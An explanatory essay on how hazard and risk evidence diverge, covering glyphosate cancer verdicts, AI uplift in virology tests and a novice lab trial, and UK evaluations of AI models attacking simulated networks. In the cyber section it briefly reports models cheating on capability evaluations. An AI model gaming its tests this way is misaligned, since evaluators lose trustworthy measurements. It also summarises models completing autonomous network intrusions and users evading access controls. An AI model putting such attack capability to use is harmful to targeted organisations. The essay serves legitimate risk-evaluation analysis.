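The human evidence mainly concerns non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a group of cancers of the lymphatic system. Most studies are case-control studies, in which researchers ask people with and without the disease about their past pesticide use. Researchers can gather many cases quickly this way, but patients may remember their exposure differently from healthy people. Cohort studies avoid this problem by recording pesticide use first and then tracking who falls ill, but they take many years.

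In 2015 the only cohort study was the Agricultural Health Study of American pesticide users. In that study, glyphosate users had 1.1 times the risk of lymphoma that non-users had (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 1.9). EFSA's experts gave the study extra weight, and most of them called the overall human evidence "very limited". The critics preferred the case-control studies. They noted that the cohort contained only 92 cases, compared with 650 in one pooled American analysis, and that half of its members had been followed for less than seven years, which may be too short for a cancer to develop.

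These results conflict less than one would expect from the argument over them. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of glyphosate exposure and risk of lymphohematopoietic cancers* (2016) gives a pooled relative risk of 1.3, with an interval of 1.0 to 1.6. That estimate is well within the cohort's interval. The early cohort results could neither confirm nor rule out a modest increase.

IARC called the human evidence "limited", as it later did with aspartame. EFSA called it "very limited", a small difference in wording with large consequences. The critics point out that EU rules allow a substance to be classified as a presumed human carcinogen when the evidence is limited in both humans and animals. To leave glyphosate unclassified, the EU's experts had to judge that the evidence fell below even that level.

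Later cohort results favoured the regulators. Zimmer's *Long-term Study Finds That the Pesticide Glyphosate Does Not Cause Cancer* reports that a longer follow-up of the Agricultural Health Study, which covers nearly 90,000 people in Iowa and North Carolina, found no conclusive link between glyphosate and cancer. IARC's panel had met more than two years earlier and could not take this result into account.

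### What exposure can settle

Exposure does explain why the regulators had little concern about glyphosate in food. National authorities in the EU tested more than 10,000 food samples for glyphosate between 2012 and 2014. They detected it in 6.3% of samples, and 0.2% exceeded the legal limit. Even when the EU assessors assumed that every sample that tested negative contained as much as the test could have missed, they estimated long-term intake at 0.6% of the acceptable daily intake of 0.5 mg per kilogram of body weight. For a 70 kg adult, that is about 0.2 mg a day, compared with an acceptable intake of 35 mg.

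The assessors estimate that the doses that produced tumours in mice were about 10,000 times higher than their limits. If that is right, the dispute over mouse tumours hardly matters for someone exposed through food such as bread, though it matters more for a farm worker who sprays without gloves. The margin also depends on the assumption that small doses are harmless, which an Italian experiment has since challenged.

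### The Italian rats and ECHA's answer

Panzacchi and colleagues (2025), in *Carcinogenic effects of long-term exposure from prenatal life to glyphosate*, tested glyphosate and two commercial weedkillers at the Ramazzini Institute, which also ran the disputed aspartame experiments. They gave them to more than 1,000 rats in drinking water, starting before birth and continuing for two years. They reported more tumours of several kinds, including leukaemia, in all the exposed groups. The lowest dose was the EU's acceptable daily intake (Environmental Health News, *New study links common weed killer glyphosate to several cancers*).

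If regulators accepted this result, they would have to change their estimate of risk as well as their view of the hazard. Dividing 0.5 mg per kilogram by the customary safety factor of 100 gives a limit of 0.005 mg per kilogram, or 0.35 mg a day for a 70 kg adult. The EU's deliberately high estimate of intake, about 0.2 mg, would be more than half of that limit.

BfR, the German risk assessment institute that had drafted the EU's earlier report, responded in July 2025 that the experiment's design made it hard to compare with the many existing long-term studies, and asked for the raw data. The European Commission had already asked ECHA and EFSA to examine the findings, and staff from both agencies questioned two of the researchers that December. ECHA had to weigh the experiment together with all the other cancer evidence, according to the minutes from EFSA (2026). The Commission had promised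 to amend or withdraw glyphosate's approval if either agency confirmed a problem, according to Environmental Health News' *Glyphosate safety faces renewed scrutiny after rat cancer study*.

On September 8, 2026, ECHA's committee decided that the experiment "does not change the conclusions of glyphosate's hazard assessment". Henderson's *EU Reaffirms Stance That Glyphosate is Not Carcinogenic After Considering New Data* reports that the committee promised a full explanation "within a few months". Until it appears, outsiders cannot tell whether the committee doubted the diagnoses, the statistics or the relevance of the design. The committee described its decision as one about hazard, so low human exposure was not the stated reason.

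### Three new American reviews

EPA is also reconsidering glyphosate. On September 22, 2026, it agreed with the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to widen the evidence for its review, and it expects to finish an updated risk assessment early in 2027 (Neeley, 2026, *EPA, HHS partner on glyphosate study*). HHS Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. was once on the legal team of a plaintiff who sued Monsanto over Roundup.

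In November the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences (NIEHS), part of that department, released two reviews of existing studies and a summary. Lunn and colleagues had designed the animal review to address an "apparent discrepancy in hazard conclusions" among official bodies, so the institute's scientists did not think differences in exposure explained the split either. Quraishi, Arroyave and colleagues (2026) planned the review of human studies in *Glyphosate and Glyphosate-Based Herbicides Cancer Hazard Assessment Protocol*. They identified 31 publications on cancers of the blood and lymph, but many covered the same people. The eight publications from cohort studies, for instance, described only two study populations, which overlapped.

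Gillam (2026) reports in *New Research Bolsters Evidence That Glyphosate Herbicide Can Cause Cancer* that the human review found a "positive association" between glyphosate products and these cancers. It also found that chance "cannot be reasonably ruled out", because different studies pointed to different types of lymphoma. The animal review found an association between glyphosate and cancer in animals relevant to humans. In the summary, the scientists wrote that glyphosate "may be a human carcinogen" but that the effects were generally small and did not appear in every study.

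Both sides claimed support from these findings, and both overstated it. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Three New NIH Studies Link Glyphosate to Cancer* (2026), a press release from a campaign group, said that the findings mirrored IARC's verdict. The blogger Health Nerd (2026), in *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn’t Cause Cancer*, said that they basically agreed with EPA's. NIEHS dropped its original plan to grade the strength of the human and animal evidence, so it issued nothing equivalent to IARC's Group 2A. But "may be a human carcinogen" is much less reassuring than EPA's "not likely to be".

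Health Nerd's best argument is that the studies the reviewers rated highest for quality, the Agricultural Health Study and a large pooled analysis called InterLymph, showed no clear link between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma. That is a good reason to doubt that glyphosate is a cancer hazard. Health Nerd also objects that most of the tumours in the Italian rats appeared at 50 mg per kilogram a day, far more than people eat. The high dose is relevant to the risk from food, but it doesn't show that glyphosate can't cause cancer.

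The campaign group says that NIEHS and EPA reviewed largely the same evidence and differed mainly in their rules for assessing it. It also says that the appeals court threw out EPA's finding partly because the agency had departed from its own cancer guidelines. If so, sharing every study would not be enough to produce agreement, though it would make the source of the disagreement much easier to find.

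### Who decides what the label says

American courts had to decide glyphosate cases while scientists were still arguing. John Durnell, who had used Roundup for about 20 years, developed non-Hodgkin lymphoma and sued Monsanto in Missouri in 2019. A jury awarded him $1.25 million because Monsanto had not put a cancer warning on the label. A Missouri appeals court upheld the award, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision by seven votes to two on June 25, 2026.

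The majority relied on the federal pesticide law, which bars states from imposing labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. EPA had approved Roundup's label without a cancer warning, and a manufacturer must use the approved label until EPA approves or requires another, so a state jury could not penalise Monsanto for using it. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, dissented. In her view, both federal and Missouri law require an adequate warning, and EPA's approval is only a judgement that a label meets that standard, which a court could later find to be wrong.

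The justices decided whose judgement governs the label, but not whether glyphosate causes cancer. EPA may still order a warning if it concludes from its new review that one is needed, and states may still restrict or ban the product. Plaintiffs can also sue on grounds other than a failure to warn, as the law professor Michael Herz explains in The Regulatory Review's *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme*. Hjelmaas, in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*, nevertheless expects the decision to defeat the main claim in thousands of cases. By mid-2026 Monsanto had settled more than 100,000 claims for about $11 billion.

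The legal test for a label also differs from the questions that IARC and ECHA ask. Federal law requires warnings that protect people from "unreasonable" risk, and EPA must take the pesticide's costs and benefits into account, which makes this a risk management decision. Durnell's jury had to decide whether Roundup had caused his illness and whether Monsanto should have warned him. A scientist could consistently think that glyphosate is a carcinogen, that it probably did not cause Durnell's cancer and that the label needs no warning.

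### What agencies would have to share

IARC and JECFA had largely the same studies of aspartame, so outsiders could see how much of their disagreement came from exposure and how much from their views of the hazard. On glyphosate, IARC and EFSA used different sets of studies, assessed different products, counted different doses and trusted different statistics, so it is unclear how much of their disagreement came from the distinction between hazard and risk.

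To make the explanation testable, agencies would need to share the full reports of the rodent studies with each other and say whether their verdict covers glyphosate, Roundup or both. They would also need to state which doses count towards a hazard and publish that verdict separately from any estimate of risk. If two agencies then agreed that Roundup can cause lymphoma but disagreed about the danger to farmers or consumers, it would make sense to check whether exposure explains the difference. If they still disagreed about whether the evidence is strong enough to say that it can cause lymphoma, measuring residues in bread would not resolve the dispute.

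## Biology: expert-level test scores and a laboratory trial with novices

Evidence about AI and biological weapons can look contradictory, like the verdicts on glyphosate. By early 2025, AI models outscored most virologists on questions about practical work with viruses. That summer, 153 beginners attempted related work in a laboratory, and those who could use leading models completed it no more often than those who had only the internet.

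The questions and the trial both provided evidence about hazard, but neither estimated risk. The questions tested what models know, and the trial tested how much models help beginners in a supervised laboratory. Any conflict between the two results is therefore about the hazard.

### What the virology questions test

SecureBio, which works to prevent pandemics, built the Virology Capabilities Test to find out whether models can give the kind of advice virologists seek from colleagues when an experiment fails. Each of its 322 questions describes a laboratory problem and asks what went wrong or what to do next, and 221 include an image. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their own work. Other experts reviewed each question without knowing who had written it, and SecureBio dropped those that non-experts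 could answer by searching the web. It also left out general methods of molecular and cell biology, as well as some virology it considered too hazardous.

For comparison, SecureBio tested virologists only on questions that matched the specialties they had named. They averaged 22.1%, although they could use the internet, as the research group Epoch AI notes. The answer key records what a few experts agreed on, so the score doesn't show how often virologists make the right decision in a laboratory, where they can ask a colleague or repeat the experiment if they are unsure. SecureBio concludes that individual virologists were worse than it had expected at identifying the consensus. Models may be good at reproducing it because they have learned from so much expert writing.

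| Test-taker | Score |
|---|---|
| Virologists, each on their own specialties | 22.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 33.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 37.6% |
| o3 (2025) | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | about 54% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | about 61% |

The score for OpenAI's o3 covers the whole test, whereas each expert answered only part of it. On matched questions, o3 outscored 94% of the experts. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, had already beaten the median expert. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 outscored every expert who had taken the test when SecureBio tested it in April 2026, and SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives the same result for its successor. The latest figure, from SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), excludes questions that the model refused, so it measures the model's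 knowledge and not what customers can get from it.

Once a model outscores every expert on a test, a few more points are little evidence of how much it could help anyone. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, found that many tasks in biology benchmarks are no longer informative, but that models had recently gained most on difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real-world risk. Biology benchmarks can therefore still measure progress, but with fewer of their tasks.

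SecureBio cautions that its test "does not measure hazardousness per se", because it covers only standard methods that researchers use for beneficial work. A high score is still evidence of a hazard, because a model that can help a vaccine researcher fix a failed experiment could probably help an attacker do the same. The score is much weaker evidence about risk. All the leading AI companies have cited SecureBio's tests in documents about their models, but SecureBio wrote in its *2025 in Review* that how benchmark performance translates into real-world risk "remains an open question".

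The biochemist Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests treating evaluations like any other experiment, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims the measurement supports. A good multiple-choice score may show recognition rather than recall, since many people who cannot name the capital of Laos would pick Vientiane from a list of four cities. The virology test partly avoids this problem because evaluators can ask for open-ended answers or require test-takers to select every correct option. Batalis also warns that a model that can spot errors planted in published protocols may not be able to help a user whose own experiment has failed. The virology questions concern failed experiments, but an expert has already noticed each failure and described it in the right terms. A beginner would have to notice and describe the failure unaided, then carry out the model's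 answer in the laboratory.

### Novices answering questions with a model

Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave beginners the virology test and other sets of biology tasks, all on a computer, and compared those who could use language models with those who had only the internet. On the virology test, beginners averaged 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, slightly higher than SecureBio's virologists had scored.

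Across all the tasks, beginners' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17% with models, roughly a 3.4-fold increase. Zhang and colleagues report that beginners with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio.

A person could achieve such a gain just by copying the model's answer. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, therefore recommend comparing people with ordinary tools, the model alone, and people with the model. Zhang and colleagues made that comparison and found that assisted beginners often came close to or exceeded the models' own accuracy. These beginners could get useful answers out of a model, although the tests told them what to ask.

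### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, a research nonprofit, tested whether that help carries over to physical work. The trial, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June 26 to August 22, 2025. Participants had at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory methods. Most were undergraduates, and half came from the biological sciences. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions.

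The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and language models, and 76 to use the internet alone. The first group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biological requests. For the other group, the researchers blocked every AI tool they knew of, including the AI summaries in search engines. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models. Nobody could ask an outsider for help, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

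Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory but received only a statement of each goal. They had to find their own methods and choose their own materials. Three of the five tasks were "core" tasks, which together stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus that cannot replicate by itself. The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was success at all three. The table combines their result for that outcome with the rates for single tasks in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

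| Task | Models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Only four people with models and five without completed the core tasks. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions count as failures in these figures.

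The other results slightly favour the models. The difference in cell culture narrowly missed statistical significance in the full group (P = 0.059), but it was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, where 80% of those with models succeeded, compared with 63% of those without. People with models also completed that task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps and found that, for 21 of them, more people with models than without reached the step. They also pooled the data from all five tasks and estimated that models raise success on a typical task 1.42-fold, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and about an 86% probability that models help at all. Because they devised this pooled analysis after the trial, having seen how few people finished, it is better read as a reason to run another trial than as a finding of modest uplift.

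### How much uplift the trial can rule out

A result that is not statistically significant does not prove that models made no difference. If 6.6% of beginners succeed with the internet alone, the confidence interval for success with models runs from 1.6% to 17%. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group to succeed. Because so few did, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

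Before the results came out, biologists and skilled forecasters predicted that 12% of beginners would succeed with the internet alone and 27% with models. The result surprised many of them, but their predicted ratio, 2.25, is inside the confidence interval, so they may have been roughly right about it. The trial is evidence against the 15-point gain they expected. A standard calculation from the same counts puts the difference between the groups between 10 percentage points fewer successes with models and 7 points more. The forecasters therefore overestimated how many beginners could do the work at all, and with it how many extra people would succeed because of a model.

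Vaccaro and colleagues propose a way to avoid this ambiguity. They express uplift as the ratio of people's performance with the model to their performance without it. Researchers would first name the smallest uplift that would matter for safety, then recruit enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting it. If they found no significant effect, they would have to show that the true value lies within limits set in advance. Vaccaro and colleagues give fivefold uplift as an example of a level that would matter. The trial's interval ends at 2.62, so its result is reassuring if the level of concern is fivefold uplift, but not if it is a doubling.

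A laboratory trial cannot determine where to set the limit, because that depends on how much harm a given uplift would do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, respondents associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

A ratio also doesn't show the baseline success rate. Rises from 1 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000 and from 10% to 50% are both fivefold. If nobody succeeds without the model and somebody succeeds with it, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues would flag for the highest level of scrutiny. In a trial of this size, an infinite ratio could easily occur by chance. Even if 2% of beginners could do the work unaided, a control group of 76 would contain no successes about one time in five. Reports should give the success rates and their difference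 along with the ratio.

### Wrong advice from the models

Hong and colleagues offer two main explanations for why models that beat virologists on tests helped beginners so little. Benchmarks may miss much of what makes laboratory work hard, and beginners may not know what to ask or may fail to notice when an answer is wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because watching someone do a task teaches hand skills better than text does. The participants may also have used the models poorly, as 40% of those with access never uploaded an image. Under either explanation, a better model might not help much until beginners got better at using it.

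*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later study of the same trial, attributes more of the lack of uplift to the models. It presents an analysis by SecureBio and RAND of participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with models. The analysis focuses on molecular cloning, where participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list before assembling anything. That choice needs no manual skill, so a good model should be able to make it.

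In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people with models who requested materials had requested the right ones, but only 12 completed the task, which implied a 21% success rate at the hands-on step (12 of 56). Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the other 44 had requested both correct and incorrect pieces and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 of the 60 used an incorrect combination and another four used an unsuitable method, leaving 29 who could have succeeded. The success rate at the hands-on step was therefore as high as 41% (12 of 29).

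Some of the trial's failures that seemed to show the limits of text-based help were failures of knowledge. SecureBio had left general molecular biology out of the virology test, so the test could not have predicted these failures well. But Active Site had chosen its models partly for their scores on questions about cloning, so high scores on a more relevant benchmark did not guarantee good advice either.

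With better advice, all 60 people might have used the right pieces and method. If 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 would have completed the cloning task, or 32% instead of 16%. This estimate is probably too high, since people who got the choice right may also have been better in the laboratory. The effect on the main outcome, completing all three core tasks, would have been smaller still. Only 18% of the group completed virus production, a separate task for which the organisers supplied the DNA, so no more than 18% could have completed all three unless better advice on cloning had also freed time for virus production. That limit is nearly three times the internet group's 6.6%, so the mistakes could have hidden a meaningful uplift, but perfect advice on cloning would not have made virus-building easy for beginners.

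Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with poorly written questions. The trial's result still holds for models from mid-2025, but it is much less reassuring about current ones, because one cause of the low success rate has at least partly gone. Correct answers to old questions show only that a model's knowledge has improved. Finding out whether beginners would complete the work more often would require another laboratory trial with people.

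In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, SecureBio staff members Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) also argue against treating inexperience as protection, holding that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial offers some evidence for both sides of this argument. Among beginners with only the internet to help them, 55% managed cell culture, which Active Site's advisers had expected to be hard without a mentor, but 88% failed to produce even a harmless virus.

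### What it takes to run such trials

The trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year, while the virology test cost about $0.4 million, according to one of the trial's senior authors, writing for the evaluation nonprofit METR (2026). Time is a bigger difficulty than money, because companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. METR proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker benchmarks that companies apply to each model in between. This would suit only models whose safeguards a company can tighten after release, and only if the danger in the meantime is tolerable.

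Vaccaro and colleagues suggest fitting a regression to past trials to predict a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores. Researchers would then need human trials only for spot checks and for models with worrying predictions. The idea is sensible, but it needs many trials with comparable tasks. Zhang and colleagues' computer tasks and Active Site's laboratory tasks gave such different results that a prediction based on one could be badly wrong about the other.

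Such an equation would be the nearest thing AI evaluators have to a dose-response curve. Hong and colleagues found that people who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture (odds ratio 1.39, interval 0.71 to 2.73). This is weak evidence against a dose-response relationship, because people who are stuck will tend to ask more questions. Researchers could learn more by randomly assigning people to models of different ability. METR's account suggests that this is affordable, since most of the cost is fixed and adding another model is straightforward once the participants are there.

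A trial's result depends on both what the model can do and how well the participants use it. Both can change after release, as people gain practice and developers build tools on top of the model. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

Researchers cannot ethically ask beginners to make a dangerous virus, so they use a safer task as a proxy. Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to prove that performance on a proxy predicts performance on similar tasks before relying on the proxy. Active Site's virus is generally simpler to build than influenza, so success with it may overstate how many people could manage something more dangerous. Uplift might be greater on a harder task, where beginners have more to learn, or smaller if physical skill matters more.

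### From the laboratory to the world

Suppose a perfect trial, with thousands of participants and the latest models, found that exactly 5% of beginners succeeded without a model and 10% with one. If ten people made a serious attempt over a decade, models would raise the expected number of laboratory successes from 0.5 to 1. If a thousand people tried, they would raise it from 50 to 100. The trial would provide no evidence of how many people will try, and anyone who succeeded in the laboratory would still have to carry out an attack. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviews research on the gap between biosecurity evaluations and an estimate of real-world risk.

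The trial removed some barriers that a real attacker would face. Active Site's participants had a working laboratory and a stock of materials, and they did the tasks separately, without having to combine them into one project. An attacker would need to obtain equipment and materials without raising suspicion, and then turn the product into something that causes harm. Other conditions made the work harder than it might be for an attacker. Participants had only eight weeks, could not study the tasks at home and could not ask a friend with a biology degree. The trial's success rates could therefore be higher or lower than those of real attempts.

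An attacker might also avoid most of the laboratory work. Turner's *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) describes a beginner who designs an experiment with a model and has trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out, a case that neither Hong's team nor Zhang's tested. The beginner's lack of manual skill would then hardly matter. In *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (2026), Turner discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents plan experiments and operate the equipment. People still had to build it, prepare its supplies and deal with some breakdowns, and its makers did not test whether beginners could use it for dangerous work. This route could plausibly succeed despite the trial's result, but its success rate has not yet been measured.

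There is a little evidence about who tries to use AI models for biological weapons work. According to *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026), Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that it had disrupted five possible cases of people using its models in ways that could support the development of such weapons. Two involved research that makes dangerous viruses more potent. The company saw the cases as evidence that research efforts linked to "state actors of concern" regularly get around its access controls, not as a sign that an attack was imminent.

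Five cases are too few to estimate a rate of attempts. They are only the cases one company noticed over about nine months, and Anthropic acknowledges that it is hard to tell what such users intend. Bettelheim and Owens also cite a survey of expert opinion, which does not count attempts. Of the more than 100 national security experts surveyed, 70% thought that AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a biological weapon or will do so within two to three years.

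The cases also involve researchers with state support, whereas Active Site studied undergraduates. Such researchers already have laboratories and practical skills, so the uplift that undergraduates got from a model is weak evidence of what these researchers would get. Measuring that would take trials with teams of experts, which METR expects to be substantially harder to run because experts are harder to recruit than students and success is harder to define for new research than for an established procedure.

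## Cyber: the UK tests of Claude Mythos Preview

An AI model can carry out a computer attack from start to finish, whereas a beginner with good advice on growing a virus still has to do the laboratory work. Evaluators can therefore have a model attack a simulated company network and count how often it takes control. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, did this with Claude Mythos Preview, a new model that Anthropic had decided not to release to the public.

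The results seemed to support opposite conclusions. Mythos Preview could take over a whole network without human help, which suggested that Anthropic was right to hold it back. But nobody was defending that network, which suggested that the danger was exaggerated. The first conclusion rests on the hazard, which AISI measured, and the second on an assumption about exposure, which it did not measure.

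### The April and May results

AISI began with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve hidden data. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

Each challenge tests a few skills in isolation, but a real attacker has to chain dozens of steps across many machines. To test this, AISI built simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network, and attacking it takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours to complete the attack. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best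 model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. It got stuck in the part of the network made up of ordinary office computers, so the failure provides little evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

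Ten attempts are too few to give a precise success rate. The 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65% for 3 successes out of 10, and about 26% to 88% for 6 out of 10. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, the newer one would do at least this much better on The Last Ones about 18% of the time. Its success on Cooling Tower, which the older version never finished, makes a real improvement more likely.

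The scores also depend on how much computing AISI allowed. It capped each attempt on the ranges at 100 million tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes, and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached the cap. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on the two ranges, reports the same pattern in seven earlier models. Each time the computing budget was multiplied by the same factor, progress rose by a similar amount, with no plateau. An attacker who could pay for more computing could therefore get further than AISI did. Cheating, on the other hand, may inflate scores. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so evaluators need to check how a model succeeded as well as how often.

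AISI also tracks the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they would take a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of task models complete 80% of the time was doubling every 8 months, or growing almost threefold a year. By February 2026 its estimate was a doubling every 4.7 months, or almost sixfold a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded both trends, but AISI could not tell by how much, because only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

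### What the ranges left out

AISI described several ways its ranges were easier than real networks. They had no active defenders and lacked common defensive tools. The model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. It also started with access to the network, and AISI had told it to attack.

AISI concluded from this that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access. AISI wrote that it "cannot say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

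A simplified calculation shows how much defenders might lower the success rate. If a security team had a 5% chance of noticing and stopping the attacker at each of the 32 steps, only 19% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed would get through (0.95 to the 32nd power is 0.19), and a 30% success rate would fall to about 6%. If the chance at each step were only 1%, the success rate would be about 22%. AISI had no data on detection, so it could not say which figure was more realistic.

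Even the lower figure may not be reassuring, because an attacker can run a model against many targets. At a success rate of 6%, an attacker who targeted 1,000 such networks would break into about 60 of them.

### Anthropic's restricted release

Anthropic gave only about 50 companies access to Mythos Preview and cited safety as the reason. Some critics thought this was an overreaction or a bid for publicity, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the White House began to rethink its hands-off approach to AI after Anthropic called the model too dangerous to release publicly.

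Anthropic's stated concern in restricting the model was its ability to find serious software vulnerabilities. Within a few weeks, the company's partners had used Mythos Preview to find what Anthropic's Logan Graham described as "many thousands" of vulnerabilities of estimated high or critical severity. AISI's figures were not the public basis for the restrictions, because AISI published them after Anthropic had announced the model.

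A large number of vulnerabilities may allow only a few attacks. *FrontierCyber*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, explains that the faulty code may not run in the version people use, or an attacker may have no way to reach it. AISI's ranges were useful partly because the model had to exploit weaknesses to take control of a network.

XBOW, a company that specialises in simulated attacks, tested Mythos Preview with ten experts and called it "a major advance". The model missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Claude Opus 4.6. But XBOW also found that giving GPT-5.5 more time often produced equal or better results at a lower cost. If so, restricting Mythos Preview limited attackers' options less than one would expect from its lead in AISI's April tests.

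The case for the restrictions is based on the hazard. Anthropic had a model that could do serious damage if misused and could not predict who would misuse it, so it restricted access. A company can reasonably make that risk management decision without estimating how many attacks would follow a public release.

The critics' case is about risk, so they need to show that wider access would have caused little additional harm. AISI's caveats alone cannot show that. AISI had not tested Mythos Preview against a well-defended network, so its results do not show that the model would fail against one. The caveats also do not reassure an organisation whose network resembles The Last Ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reported the caveats along with AISI's advice that security teams should improve their basic protection.

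Tests on defended networks would give better evidence about the hazard. The critics would also need evidence about exposure, such as the share of real networks that are as weak as AISI's range and the number of attackers who could get a comparable model. AISI reported in July that recent open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap also applied to Mythos Preview, anyone could have downloaded a model about as capable as the April version by some time between August and November 2026. The restrictions would then have given defenders only a few months to prepare before attackers could get a similar capability.

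### Later tests on better-protected networks

Irregular tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, concluded that attackers could use the model to pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but found no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". The model scored 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85%. It scored 52% on evasion, or avoiding detection, compared with 51% for the older model. OpenAI's models had therefore become better at attacking but not noticeably better at avoiding detection, which makes the absence of defenders from AISI's ranges more important.

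AISI published its own harder test on December 1. It had worked with the security company SpecterOps to build a range called Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cybersecurity agency, helped review the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that, unlike The Last Ones, the range had no planted attack route.

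| Range | Route planted for the attacker | Automated protection | Security team responding | Completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Yes | No | No | Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 (April), 6 of 10 (newer version, May) |
| Zero Energy | No | Yes | No | GPT-6 Astra: 11 of 11; GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12 |

GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on Zero Energy. The two Astra models succeeded by devising new techniques and building their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168 a run. Its fastest run took five hours, the figure in the headline of *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

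Twelve successes in 12 runs imply a true success rate of at least about 74%, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval. This answers much of the question AISI left open in April. Some models can now break into a network with serious protection, at least when nobody responds to the attack.

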